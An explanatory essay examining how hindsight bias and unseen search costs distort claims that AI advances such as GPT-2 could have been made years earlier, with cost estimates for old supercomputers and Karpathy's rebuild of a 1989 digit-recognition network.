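# Hindsight bias in claims that AI breakthroughs could have come earlier

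## What an early-invention claim says, and how hindsight affects it

A supercomputer from 2005 could have trained GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, according to a rough estimate of the arithmetic required. Why did nobody train it in 2005?

An early-invention claim holds that researchers could have made a given AI advance years before they did. The evidence is usually either a reimplementation that takes little computing power to run, or a calculation that compares the computing power the system needed with what an older machine could deliver. A reimplementation is a past system built again, usually with later knowledge, tools or hardware. Both kinds of evidence are about the finished system, and they don't show whether anyone in 2005 could have arrived at it. That depends on how people build neural networks.

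### Training, recipes and search

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers and a rule for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random, and so does the output. To train the network, a program gives it an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word. Researchers have trained neural networks this way since the 1980s.

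Someone using the loop still has to choose the architecture, which is how the parts of the network connect, and the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of each small change). They also have to choose a training procedure and prepare the data. Together, these make up the recipe, which is everything another person would need to repeat the result.

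Researchers find recipes largely by trial, because theory gives only partial guidance on which choices will work. The choices also interact, so a learning rate that suits a shallow network can keep a deep one from learning. Failures are hard to diagnose, because if the error stops falling too early, the idea may be wrong, the learning rate may be ten times too high, or the program may have a bug. Six candidate values for each of five settings give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Nobody tries them all, but researchers without the recipe have to try some, and many of those runs fail.

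The final run is the single training run that produces the finished model. The search cost is all the other computing, labour and time that went into finding the recipe, including failed branches, which are lines of experiments that the researchers tried and left out of the finished method. The search can use much more computing than the final run. Suppose a team makes 200 trial runs, each using a twentieth of the final run's computing, before it settles on a recipe. The trials use as much computing as ten final runs, so the whole project uses as much as eleven, while somebody who starts with the recipe needs only one.

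Early-invention claims usually feed a dispute about whether a past advance was idea-limited or compute-limited. An advance was idea-limited if it was held back mainly by the lack of a method, while computing power and data were sufficient. It was compute-limited if the main obstacle was the price or speed of computing, either for the final training run or for the search for a method. People argue about this partly to assign credit and partly because the answer affects what they expect next. If past advances were mostly idea-limited, today's machines might already be able to run something much better than anyone has thought to train, and progress could jump without new hardware. If they were mostly compute-limited, growth in computing power is a better guide to progress, and hardware limits would slow it more.

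GPT-2's final training run would have fit on an old supercomputer, but that comparison leaves out the experiments needed to find the design. If those experiments would have cost ten times as much as the final run, the price of computing, rather than a lack of ideas, may still have been the obstacle.

### Recipe knowledge is not a bias

Anyone who rebuilds GPT-2 today knows which architecture to use and roughly which settings work. They also have an existence proof, since they know the result is achievable. The inventors lacked this information, which is called recipe knowledge here. Hindsight bias, by contrast, is the mistake of judging an outcome as more foreseeable or more inevitable once one knows it. The word "hindsight" covers both, and arguments about early invention often shift from one meaning to the other.

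*Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes a malpractice case in which a physician fails to detect a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. In court, a second physician, who has a more recent X-ray on which the growth is unmistakable, argues that the first should have seen it. A doctor treating the patient now should use the later X-ray, but it is a mistake to expect the first physician to have known what only that image could show. Roese and Vohs write that later knowledge is useful for present actions and future plans, but may lead to error when people use it to judge decisions already made.

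A reimplementation can be free of hindsight bias and still understate how much work the original search took. An engineer might rebuild an old network in a weekend and readily admit that the inventors had a much harder time. Her weekend still doesn't measure their effort, because she never had to try the approaches that failed. Conversely, a commentator who couldn't train a network at all may show hindsight bias by being quite sure that the method was obvious.

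Experiments in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (2023) suggest that hindsight bias and ordinary learning have a common cause. The classical procedure for inducing the bias also taught people something that they carried over to other estimates, and this kind of transferred learning could itself trigger the bias. If hindsight bias is a by-product of ordinary learning, people will have trouble telling the two apart in their own thinking.

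### What the experiments measured

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this line of research with his doctoral work. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his collected papers on the subject, he describes his contribution as devising tasks that could demonstrate the bias and distinguish it from genuine learning. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports the experiments.

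In Fischhoff's Experiment 1, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as true, so three of those groups received a false report. Students who received no report gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurka victory, which did not happen, was 21.3% without a report and 38.4% among students told that it had. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Measured in odds, reports of less likely outcomes had a larger effect,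 so hindsight may be a greater problem when judging a breakthrough that few people expected.

Outcome reports also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage noted that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were told no outcome rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78 and those who had read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11. Someone rereading AI papers from 2005 can be affected in the same way. The papers that anticipated the later success stand out, and it takes effort to notice how many others looked just as promising.

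Experiment 1 does not by itself establish an error, because people can reasonably learn from outcomes. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who already knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkas won. On hearing of another Gurka victory, the judge has good reason to raise the estimate. That justification does not apply to Experiments 2 and 3, where the students' task was to set the outcome aside. In Experiment 2, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of the uninformed group, which is not reliably less than the 10.8 points in Experiment 1. In Experiment 3, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Students who knew the outcome guessed estimates for it that were 8.7 points higher than those guessed by students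 who did not.

Experiment 3 comes closest to an early-invention claim, because both require judging what other people would have seen without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff compares reasoning back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the ways someone entering at the front might get lost. In AI research, those wrong turns are the failed branches of research.

*On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) examined the claim that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to run it. Participants read how an experiment was set up, then either learned the result or considered the same result as a hypothetical. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate. The bias shrank, but persisted,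 when participants had to explain how the opposite result could have happened.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.17, which converts to about 0.35 standard deviations for groups of equal size.

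Replications have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated both classic studies. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a mean effect of 0.60 for the replication of Fischhoff's Experiment 2, which had 890 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists 0.40 for the replication of the study of research findings, which had 608. The atlas also records two failed replications of Fischhoff's paper, from 2024 and 2025.

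Munnich and colleagues also found little bias about research findings in experiments with 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students. They suspect they removed the bias by having every participant explain an alternative outcome before giving a rating. They may be right, but a similar exercise in the 1977 work only weakened the bias.

On balance, the evidence favours a real but modest hindsight bias. A shift of ten percentage points can change a close judgment about what researchers would have seen in 2005, but it won't make an unlikely discovery seem almost certain. Leaving out the effort of searching for the discovery can distort an early-invention claim more than the bias does, because the resulting error has no similar limit.

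Knowing the field does not clearly protect against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site about human reasoning, argues that understanding can even worsen the bias, because people most underrate how surprising a discovery was when they can fit it into what they already know.

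### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. The first is memory distortion, which is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). The second is inevitability, the belief that the state of the world made the event unavoidable ("It had to happen"). The third is foreseeability, the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself ("I knew it would happen").

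Fischhoff describes a study of memory distortion that he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probabilities of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. A researcher who recalls always having expected large networks to work may be making the same mistake, so a dated email or grant proposal is better evidence than the recollection.

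A voter who is certain of having known that Obama would win the 2008 election will tend to think that he was bound to win. Roese and Vohs accordingly place the first belief, foreseeability, a level above the second, inevitability, as a broader belief that includes it. They regard the levels as only partly separable and call the evidence for separating them sparse. Their review does not cover the dates of inventions. With inventions, a person can hold one belief without the other, because hindsight can apply both to the fact that the method works and to the year it arrived.

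Hindsight makes the method seem foreseeable. Once the finished code is short and the explanation is clear, it seems obvious that a large network would learn grammar from predicting the next word. Roese and Vohs describe how people mistake the ease of reaching a conclusion for its certainty, and a clean reimplementation makes the conclusion very easy to reach. If the method seems to have been obvious in 2005, then it seems researchers should have found it sooner, and the advance looks idea-limited.

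Hindsight makes the date of an advance seem inevitable. "Computing became cheap, and then GPT-2 appeared" is a good story, and Roese and Vohs report that the bias is greater when the story is better. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can appreciate many interacting causes when they think about the future but look for one or a few when they explain the past. If people treat hardware as the only cause, the advance seems to have come exactly when hardware allowed, so it looks compute-limited. This explanation leaves out other things that might have shifted the date by some years, such as one person's hunch or a funding decision.

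People's stakes in an outcome can make them more likely to overstate or understate how foreseeable it was. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control before a setback tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they just knew. Similarly, a laboratory that missed an advance has a reason to call it unforeseeable, and an onlooker who has reimplemented it cheaply is tempted to call it foreseeable.

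Suspicion of hindsight is therefore not a general reason to reject early-invention claims. A critic who dismisses every such claim as hindsight and concludes that the breakthrough could only have come when it did avoids overestimating how foreseeable it was, but shows another form of hindsight bias, which is seeing what happened as inevitable.

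## Stating the claim and pricing the final run on old hardware

"GPT-2 was feasible in 2005" can mean at least five things. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. A computer that existed in 2005 could have carried out the final run.
2. Someone who already had the recipe could have paid for the final run.
3. Researchers could have found the recipe with the money and machines of 2005.
4. Somebody would probably have found it.
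5. People with money would have recognised its worth and paid to develop it.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. A computer may be fast enough for the final run but cost more than any language researcher can spend. A laboratory may be able to afford the final run but not the search. Even if the search is affordable, somebody has to think it worth starting, and the people with the right skills may be busy with something that looks more promising. Researchers can also discover a method long before it is widely used. Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson point out in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (May 2026) that backpropagation, which works out how each number in a network should change, came into general use in AI only in the mid-1980s, although researchers had discovered and discussed early versions many times before.

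Anyone checking an early-invention claim has to settle which of the five kinds it is and which system, year and funder it refers to. "A government laboratory that had GPT-2's recipe in late 2005 could have trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version within a year" is specific enough to check, mostly by arithmetic.

### How to price a training run

The calculation starts with the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) the run needs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of notable AI models, describes two main ways to estimate this number when a developer has not published it.

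One is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the program performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in the network) to produce an output, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens in the data × passes over the data.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real program achieves. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs spread over many chips. For example, OpenAI said it trained its image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. A V100 can perform 125 trillion FLOP per second,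 so at 30% utilisation the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because utilisation is usually a guess.

To move the run to an older machine, divide by the speed that machine would really have reached:

days = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 86,400).

The cost of the final run is its share of the machine's purchase price, spread over the machine's working life, plus electricity. One also has to check that the model would have fitted in the machine's memory, that the network could have moved data between the processors fast enough, and that the training data already existed.

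### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimates that a supercomputer from 2005 could have trained GPT-2, and puts the training run at about 10²¹ FLOP. The supercomputer is BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. By November 2005 it ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, the training run would take about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

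This assumes that the training program would have run as fast as Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. The TOP500 ranking *November 2005* (2005) lists BlueGene/L with a theoretical peak of 367 trillion FLOP per second and a Linpack speed of 280.6 trillion. Most programs run slower than Linpack. If training had reached 25% of the Linpack speed, or 70 trillion FLOP per second, the run would have taken about 165 days. At 25% of the theoretical peak, it would have taken 126 days.

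Two real programs show that this range is reasonable. NNSA (2006), the US nuclear weapons agency that used the machine, announced a record of 207.3 trillion FLOP per second, or 56% of peak, for a simulation of metals called Qbox. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) reports 70.9 trillion, or 19% of peak, for a particle physics simulation. At those speeds, 10²¹ FLOP would have taken 56 and 163 days. Training a network like GPT-2 consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which suits such machines, so the faster speed may have been achievable. But much of Qbox's improvement came from new mathematical libraries that IBM had written for BlueGene/L's processors, and a team training a language model would have needed similar help.

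The number of FLOP is less certain than the speed. OpenAI never published it, and estimates differ mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes the model made over its training text. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) estimates 10 billion tokens from the 40 GB of text that OpenAI reported, at four bytes per token. From a report on another training run, he calculates that OpenAI may have made about 42 passes over them, though he calls these numbers shaky. For 1.5 billion parameters, one pass takes 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 42 passes take 3.8 × 10²¹.

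| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Days at Linpack speed | Days at 25% of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass over 10 billion tokens | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4 | 15 |
| One pass, as dynomight calculates it | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 | 31 |
| Two days on 256 TPUv3 chips | 8 × 10²⁰ | 33 | 132 |
| The rounded figure dynomight uses | 10²¹ | 41 | 165 |
| Estimate by Sevilla and colleagues | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 103 | 413 |
| 42 passes over 10 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 156 | 625 |

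The figure for TPUv3 chips, which Google makes for neural networks, comes from what dynomight describes as internet claims without evidence. Other accounts don't settle the matter. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that OpenAI used 32 TPUv3 chips for seven days, which is 5,376 chip-hours, compared with 12,288 for 256 chips over two days. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a student's account of rebuilding the model in 2019, describes a run of around a week, with interruptions, on a group of TPUs more powerful than OpenAI's machine. A rebuilder may train for longer than the original team did, so this isn't a measurement of OpenAI's run either.

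The one-pass figures are too low, since OpenAI probably made several passes, and the other estimates in the table range from about a month to nearly two years. Dynomight's "a few weeks" is therefore at the optimistic end. The weaker claim that BlueGene/L could have carried out the run at all holds even for the longest estimate, because a 625-day run starting in late 2005 would have ended in 2007, twelve years before OpenAI released GPT-2.

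### Who could have paid for it

The $290 million price that dynomight gives for BlueGene/L is too high. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that this sum bought two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Purple. The trade publication Tech Monitor puts BlueGene/L's share at about $100 million.

If the machine had a working life of five years, each year would cost $20 million and 165 days would cost about $9 million. TOP500 lists its power draw as 1,433 kilowatts, so the run would have used 5.7 million kilowatt-hours. At six cents each, that adds about $340,000. The final run would therefore have cost between $9 million and $10 million, excluding staff and buildings. Karpathy's figure for OpenAI's 2019 run is about $43,000.

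A government or a large company could have found $10 million in 2005 for something it badly wanted, but getting the machine would have been harder. BlueGene/L did materials simulations for the nuclear weapons programme, and no other computer on the list exceeded 100 trillion FLOP per second. The runner-up, a smaller Blue Gene at IBM's research centre, reached 91 trillion on Linpack and would have needed about 507 days at a quarter of that speed. A buyer could have ordered a new machine, but would have had to pay for all of it before knowing whether the model was any good.

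The answer also depends on which recipe the buyer receives. Karpathy can now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, for about $73. If those chips run at 40% of a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second, the figures MIT FutureTech uses, his run takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. BlueGene/L could have done that in six days at 70 trillion FLOP per second. In 2005, the 2026 recipe would thus have taken about a thirtieth as long to run as the 2019 recipe, if the text it requires had existed. An engineer who rebuilds GPT-2 cheaply today and concludes that it would have been cheap in 2005 may be crediting 2005 with seven years of improvements made after GPT-2.

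### Memory, networking and text

BlueGene/L had 65,536 small computers, called nodes, each with 512 MB of memory, for a total of 32 TB. A common training method stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, the latest correction, and two running averages that steady the corrections. At four bytes per number, 1.5 billion parameters need 24 GB. That is less than a thousandth of the machine's memory but far more than one node's, so the programmers would have had to split each copy of the model across at least 47 nodes, and more to leave room for intermediate results.

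With 128 nodes per copy, the machine could have held 512 copies, each reading different text. The copies have to average their corrections after every update, and a slow network would delay this step. If each copy reads 1,024 tokens per update, the arithmetic takes about 67 seconds at 70 trillion FLOP per second. Each node then has 47 MB of corrections to share. Moreira and Salapura give 1.4 gigabits per second for each link in the main network, and even over a single link, passing 47 MB along twice takes about half a second. This estimate leaves out the intermediate results that nodes within each copy would also have had to exchange at every layer. None of this rules out the run, but the programmers would have had to write software to divide the work this way.

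The training text is harder to judge. A reader of dynomight's post asked whether anyone could have collected 40 GB of suitable text in 2005, given that OpenAI's collection held over 8 million documents and relied on Reddit. The quantity was probably not the obstacle, since 40 GB fitted on an ordinary hard disk and search engines were already indexing billions of pages.

Selecting the text would have been harder. OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up, and Reddit only opened in 2005. Without those votes, a team would have needed another way to separate readable prose from junk, such as relying on newspapers or on sites that editors had chosen. Printed books were a less convenient source because, as MIT FutureTech notes, digitising library holdings on a large scale requires good character-recognition software, which is itself a form of AI. A determined team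 could probably have assembled 40 GB of decent English, but we don't know whether GPT-2 would have been as good after training on it, because a model's quality depends partly on its training text.

### A frontier model in 1946 and 2012

Brown and Fogelson apply the same method to a much larger model. They assume that training a current frontier model such as Claude Opus takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and ask what this would have cost on ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer of 1946, and on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012. They set aside the need for new algorithms and data. The table uses their assumptions, with the intermediate results recalculated.

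| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Rented H100, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak FLOP per second | 500 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Utilisation | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Period | 9 years | 7 years | 1 hour |
| FLOP in that period | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Machine or rent | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 |
| Electricity | $237,000 | $30 million | in the rent |
| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, 2026 dollars | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

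ENIAC and nine years of electricity cost about $724,000, or $12 million after multiplying by 16.93 for inflation. That pays for 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $9 × 10²¹, about 70 million times the current annual output of the world economy. The same calculation for Titan gives $8.5 billion in the prices of the time, or about $12 billion today. On these figures, the cost fell about 719 billion-fold from ENIAC to Titan and 114-fold from Titan to the H100. The article gives the first drop as "719 trillion-fold", which appears to be a slip.

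The inputs for Titan are less certain than the result suggests. Brown and Fogelson say that two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, judged 25% utilisation to be historically reasonable. The $12 billion estimate also depends on spreading each machine's price over seven years. One Titan would have needed about 470 years for the run, so the estimate corresponds to 67 Titans working for seven years. Finishing the run within one year would have required 470 Titans, at a purchase price of about $46 billion.

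Basing the estimate on the most powerful supercomputer can also make the run look more expensive than it had to be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* prices the same 10²⁶ FLOP on the GTX 580, the $300 graphics card used to train AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet took two of these cards five to six days. In Epoch AI's simulation, which accounts for memory and the delays in moving data between cards, about 16 million of them could have finished the larger run in three months, at a cost of around $5 billion for the cards. That figure excludes electricity, buildings and cabling, several of the hardware figures are guesses, and it is unclear whether Nvidia could have supplied so many cards. Still, both estimates put the final run within reach of a rich state or one of the largest companies in 2012, if it had been given the recipe and the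 data.

### What the price can settle

Pricing a run is most useful when the result is absurdly high. Nobody could have trained a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in 1946, and no plausible correction to the assumptions changes that. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the run would still cost 70,000 times the world's current output. A narrow failure is weaker evidence. If an old machine is three times too slow, the error in the FLOP estimate may account for the whole gap, since Epoch AI allows a factor of three in either direction even for figures it labels "confident". The price also applies only to a particular training recipe. Karpathy's run shows that a later recipe can reach a similar score with far less computing, so a high price for OpenAI's version of GPT-2 would not prove that every model of that quality was unaffordable.

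An affordable price supports only the two weakest meanings of "feasible". BlueGene/L could very probably have carried out GPT-2's final run, and an institution with about $10 million, the recipe, suitable text and access to the machine could have paid for it. At the slower speed, a search for the recipe that used ten times the computation of the final run would have occupied BlueGene/L for another four and a half years.

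## Listing what the rebuilder knows that the inventors did not

The length of such a search would have depended on how much of the method people in 2005 still had to find. Much of what a rebuilder copies is now so ordinary that they may not think of it as knowledge. Listing each part of the rebuild makes it easier to see which parts came from later work.

### The checklist

| Item | What the rebuilder may have taken from later work |
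| --- | --- |
| Architecture | How the layers connect, and which function each unit applies to its input |
| Loss function | The formula for how wrong an output is |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns the error into changes to the parameters, with its default settings |
| Initialisation | The range of the random starting values |
| Data selection | Which examples to use and which to leave out |
| Model size | How many parameters to use, and how much data for that many |
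| Evaluation target | Which test counts, and what score is good enough |
| Software | Libraries that already work and keep the machine busy |
| Existence proof | The knowledge that the result is achievable |

The first check for each item is whether it existed in the year of the claim. If it didn't, somebody would have had to invent it. Even if it did, researchers would have needed trial runs to pick it out from alternatives that may have looked just as good, though that is a smaller obstacle than inventing it.

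The best way to find out how much an item matters is to restore the old version and retrain. This works for everything on the list except the existence proof, since a rebuilder can't forget that the method works. Few rebuilders test the items systematically. Andrej Karpathy came close in 2022, when he rebuilt a network from 1989 and then modernised it one or two changes at a time.

### A digit recogniser from 1989

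Yann LeCun and colleagues described the original network in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). It had 9,760 parameters and learned to read handwritten digits from 7,291 greyscale images, each 16 pixels square. Training took 23 passes over the images and three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop. The 1989 network misread 102 test images, or about 5%.

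Karpathy's reconstruction only approximated the original. The original images have probably been lost, so he took digits from MNIST, a larger collection, shrank them to the old size and drew a random sample. The inventors knew how two of the layers were connected and how the starting values were set, but Karpathy had to guess at both, because the 1989 paper does not explain the connections and the formula for the starting values is hard to read in the surviving file. He also used a simpler optimiser than the original.

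The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test images, 20 fewer than the 1989 network. This doesn't show an improvement, because the images differ from those used in 1989, so the fair baseline for later changes is 82 errors. Karpathy then began what he called cheating with time travel. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Passes | Training error | Test images misread |
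| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the rebuilt network) | 23 | 0.62% | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0% | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 0% | 72 |
| Shifted images | 60 | 1.70% | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.47% | 32 |

The 1989 loss function was the squared distance between the network's ten outputs and a target of +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Cross-entropy treats the outputs as probabilities. If the network gives the right digit a probability p, the loss is −log p, which grows steeply as p approaches zero. After the switch to cross-entropy, the network got every training image right but misread five more test images than before. It was overfitting, meaning it had fitted the peculiarities of the training images at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

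A difference of five errors could be chance, but a researcher in 1989 who judged each change by its test score would have had little reason to keep this one. Karpathy, who kept it, knew several remedies for overfitting and was working when cross-entropy had become the standard loss for classification. He had the advantage of knowing which disappointing results to ignore, and that knowledge isn't visible in the finished code.

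AdamW, the new optimiser, adapts the size of the changes to each parameter separately. In the software library Karpathy used, it also applies weight decay by default, which pulls the parameters towards zero and reduces overfitting. He noted that this second change came with the switch to AdamW.

The largest gain came from shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw slightly different pictures on each pass. Karpathy also increased the number of passes to 60, and checked that extra passes alone did not help much. Shifting an image by one pixel did not require later mathematics or a faster machine, but the paper does not mention the technique, and Karpathy wondered whether it was a more recent idea.

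Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Here it switches off a quarter of the units feeding the layer with the most parameters. Karpathy also replaced the older tanh function with ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, because tanh combines badly with dropout. When he tried ReLU alone in the original network, it made no substantial difference, so he gives dropout most of the credit for the last step.

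Altogether, errors fell by 61% with the same training images and nearly the same network. Training took almost four times as long, which on the 1989 workstation would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three. That workstation could therefore have run a much better training recipe than the one its owners had.

Finding that recipe would have taken longer. Even if every change had been the right one to try, training the five versions in the table would have taken the workstation about four weeks, compared with about a quarter of an hour on Karpathy's laptop. Karpathy also tried things that didn't work. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of each set of parameters from its direction, brought no substantial improvement. A miniature vision transformer, a much newer architecture for images, couldn't match the old network at the same size.

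The final count of 32 errors probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. Karpathy checked the errors on the same 2,007 test images after each change while deciding what to try next, so some changes may have helped on those images only by luck. But the fall from 82 errors to 32 is too large for luck to explain most of it.

He also tried both recipes with 50,000 training images. The old one misread 54 test images and the modern one 24. He concluded that a larger dataset would have been an effective improvement in 1989, though someone would have had to pay people to label the images. It would also have required a lot of computing. He trained the old recipe for 100 passes over the larger set, which is 30 times as many image presentations as in 1989 and would have taken the workstation about three months. Fewer passes might have been enough, but somebody in 1989 would have had to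 find that out.

### What a default setting contains

When Karpathy switched to AdamW, he set the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and added "of course". Someone who didn't already know that value might try nine, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. At three days each on the 1989 workstation, the trials would take 27 days and cover only one setting for one optimiser and one network.

Most users never change the optimiser's other settings, too. Adam, which AdamW is based on, dates from 2014. People have since used it on a wide variety of networks, and Karpathy describes it as a strong baseline that needs little or no tuning. That reputation comes from other people's trial runs. Someone who uses the default settings benefits from those runs without having to do them, and may honestly report that no search was necessary.

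Karpathy has since built more of this knowledge into *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), his program for training small language models. The user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates the width of the network, the learning rate adjustments, the length of training and the other hyperparameters. An engineer who trains a model with it therefore relies on dozens of decisions already made in the program.

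A default tuned under one set of conditions can also be wrong under others. According to the nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify, the program originally averaged its corrections over batches of half a million tokens, a size Karpathy had tuned on a 12-layer model. The model that matches GPT-2 has about twice as many layers, and doubling its batch size cut the training time by 5%.

### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

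By Karpathy's figures, which Willison quotes, the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 per year. Only part of this reduction is relevant to whether a breakthrough could have come earlier. A training recipe that needs fewer operations would have helped researchers in 2005, but the cheaper chips did not exist then.

The cost of a run is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation),

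so the reduction has three parts. For 2019, Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens and gives a TPUv3 device a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second at $8 an hour. For 2026, Mintlify's documentation records 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the $73 run, somewhat more than the 3.5 × 10¹⁹ that an assumed utilisation of 40% suggests. The H100s cost about $3 an hour each and have a peak speed of 990 trillion. The table combines these inputs.

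| | 2019 | January 2026 | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP for the run | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21× |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3× |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5× |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590× |

The hardware factor is the most reliable because it comes from prices and specifications. The first and third factors depend on how many passes OpenAI made over its text. Gundlach assumes ten and thinks the true number could reasonably be three times higher or lower. Three times as many passes would raise the first factor to 62 and lower the third to 1.5. One-third as many would lower the first to 7 and raise the third to 13.5. Their product stays at about 94 in both cases, so most of the reduction came from something other than cheaper chips.

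A second comparison avoids the uncertainty about 2019. Morales reports in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* that Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 2024 in 24 hours on eight H100s, for $672. The January 2026 run also used eight H100s and took 3.04 hours. The time fell almost eightfold without new hardware, although the comparison is not exact because the two runs aimed at different tests.

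Gundlach divides the earlier drop, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024, into a factor of 11 for hardware, 3 for fewer operations and a remaining 2.25 for better use of the chips. His hardware factor may be too high because he gives the H100 a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice the figure in the table above. With the lower speed, the hardware factor falls to 5.5 and the remainder rises to 4.5. Gundlach warns that the inputs are noisy enough for the remainder to be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

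Separating the data from the rest of the recipe is harder. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, suggests the 600-fold reduction might consist of factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for better data. He chose the four numbers to multiply to 600, and says he has no experience of training language models and did not check the split in detail. Gundlach guesses a lower factor for data quality, 2 to 4 for a dataset of fixed size. He thinks OpenAI could have saved a good deal simply by collecting more text and repeating it less.

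The nanochat leaderboard gives a direct but narrow measurement. In February 2026, lower-precision arithmetic and a slightly larger model cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, and a larger batch size cut it to 2.76. In March, switching to a different collection of text, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut it to 2.02 hours. That switch saved 27%, even though the old text was already a carefully filtered selection of educational web pages. An engineer who chooses better data this way may think of it as only downloading a different file.

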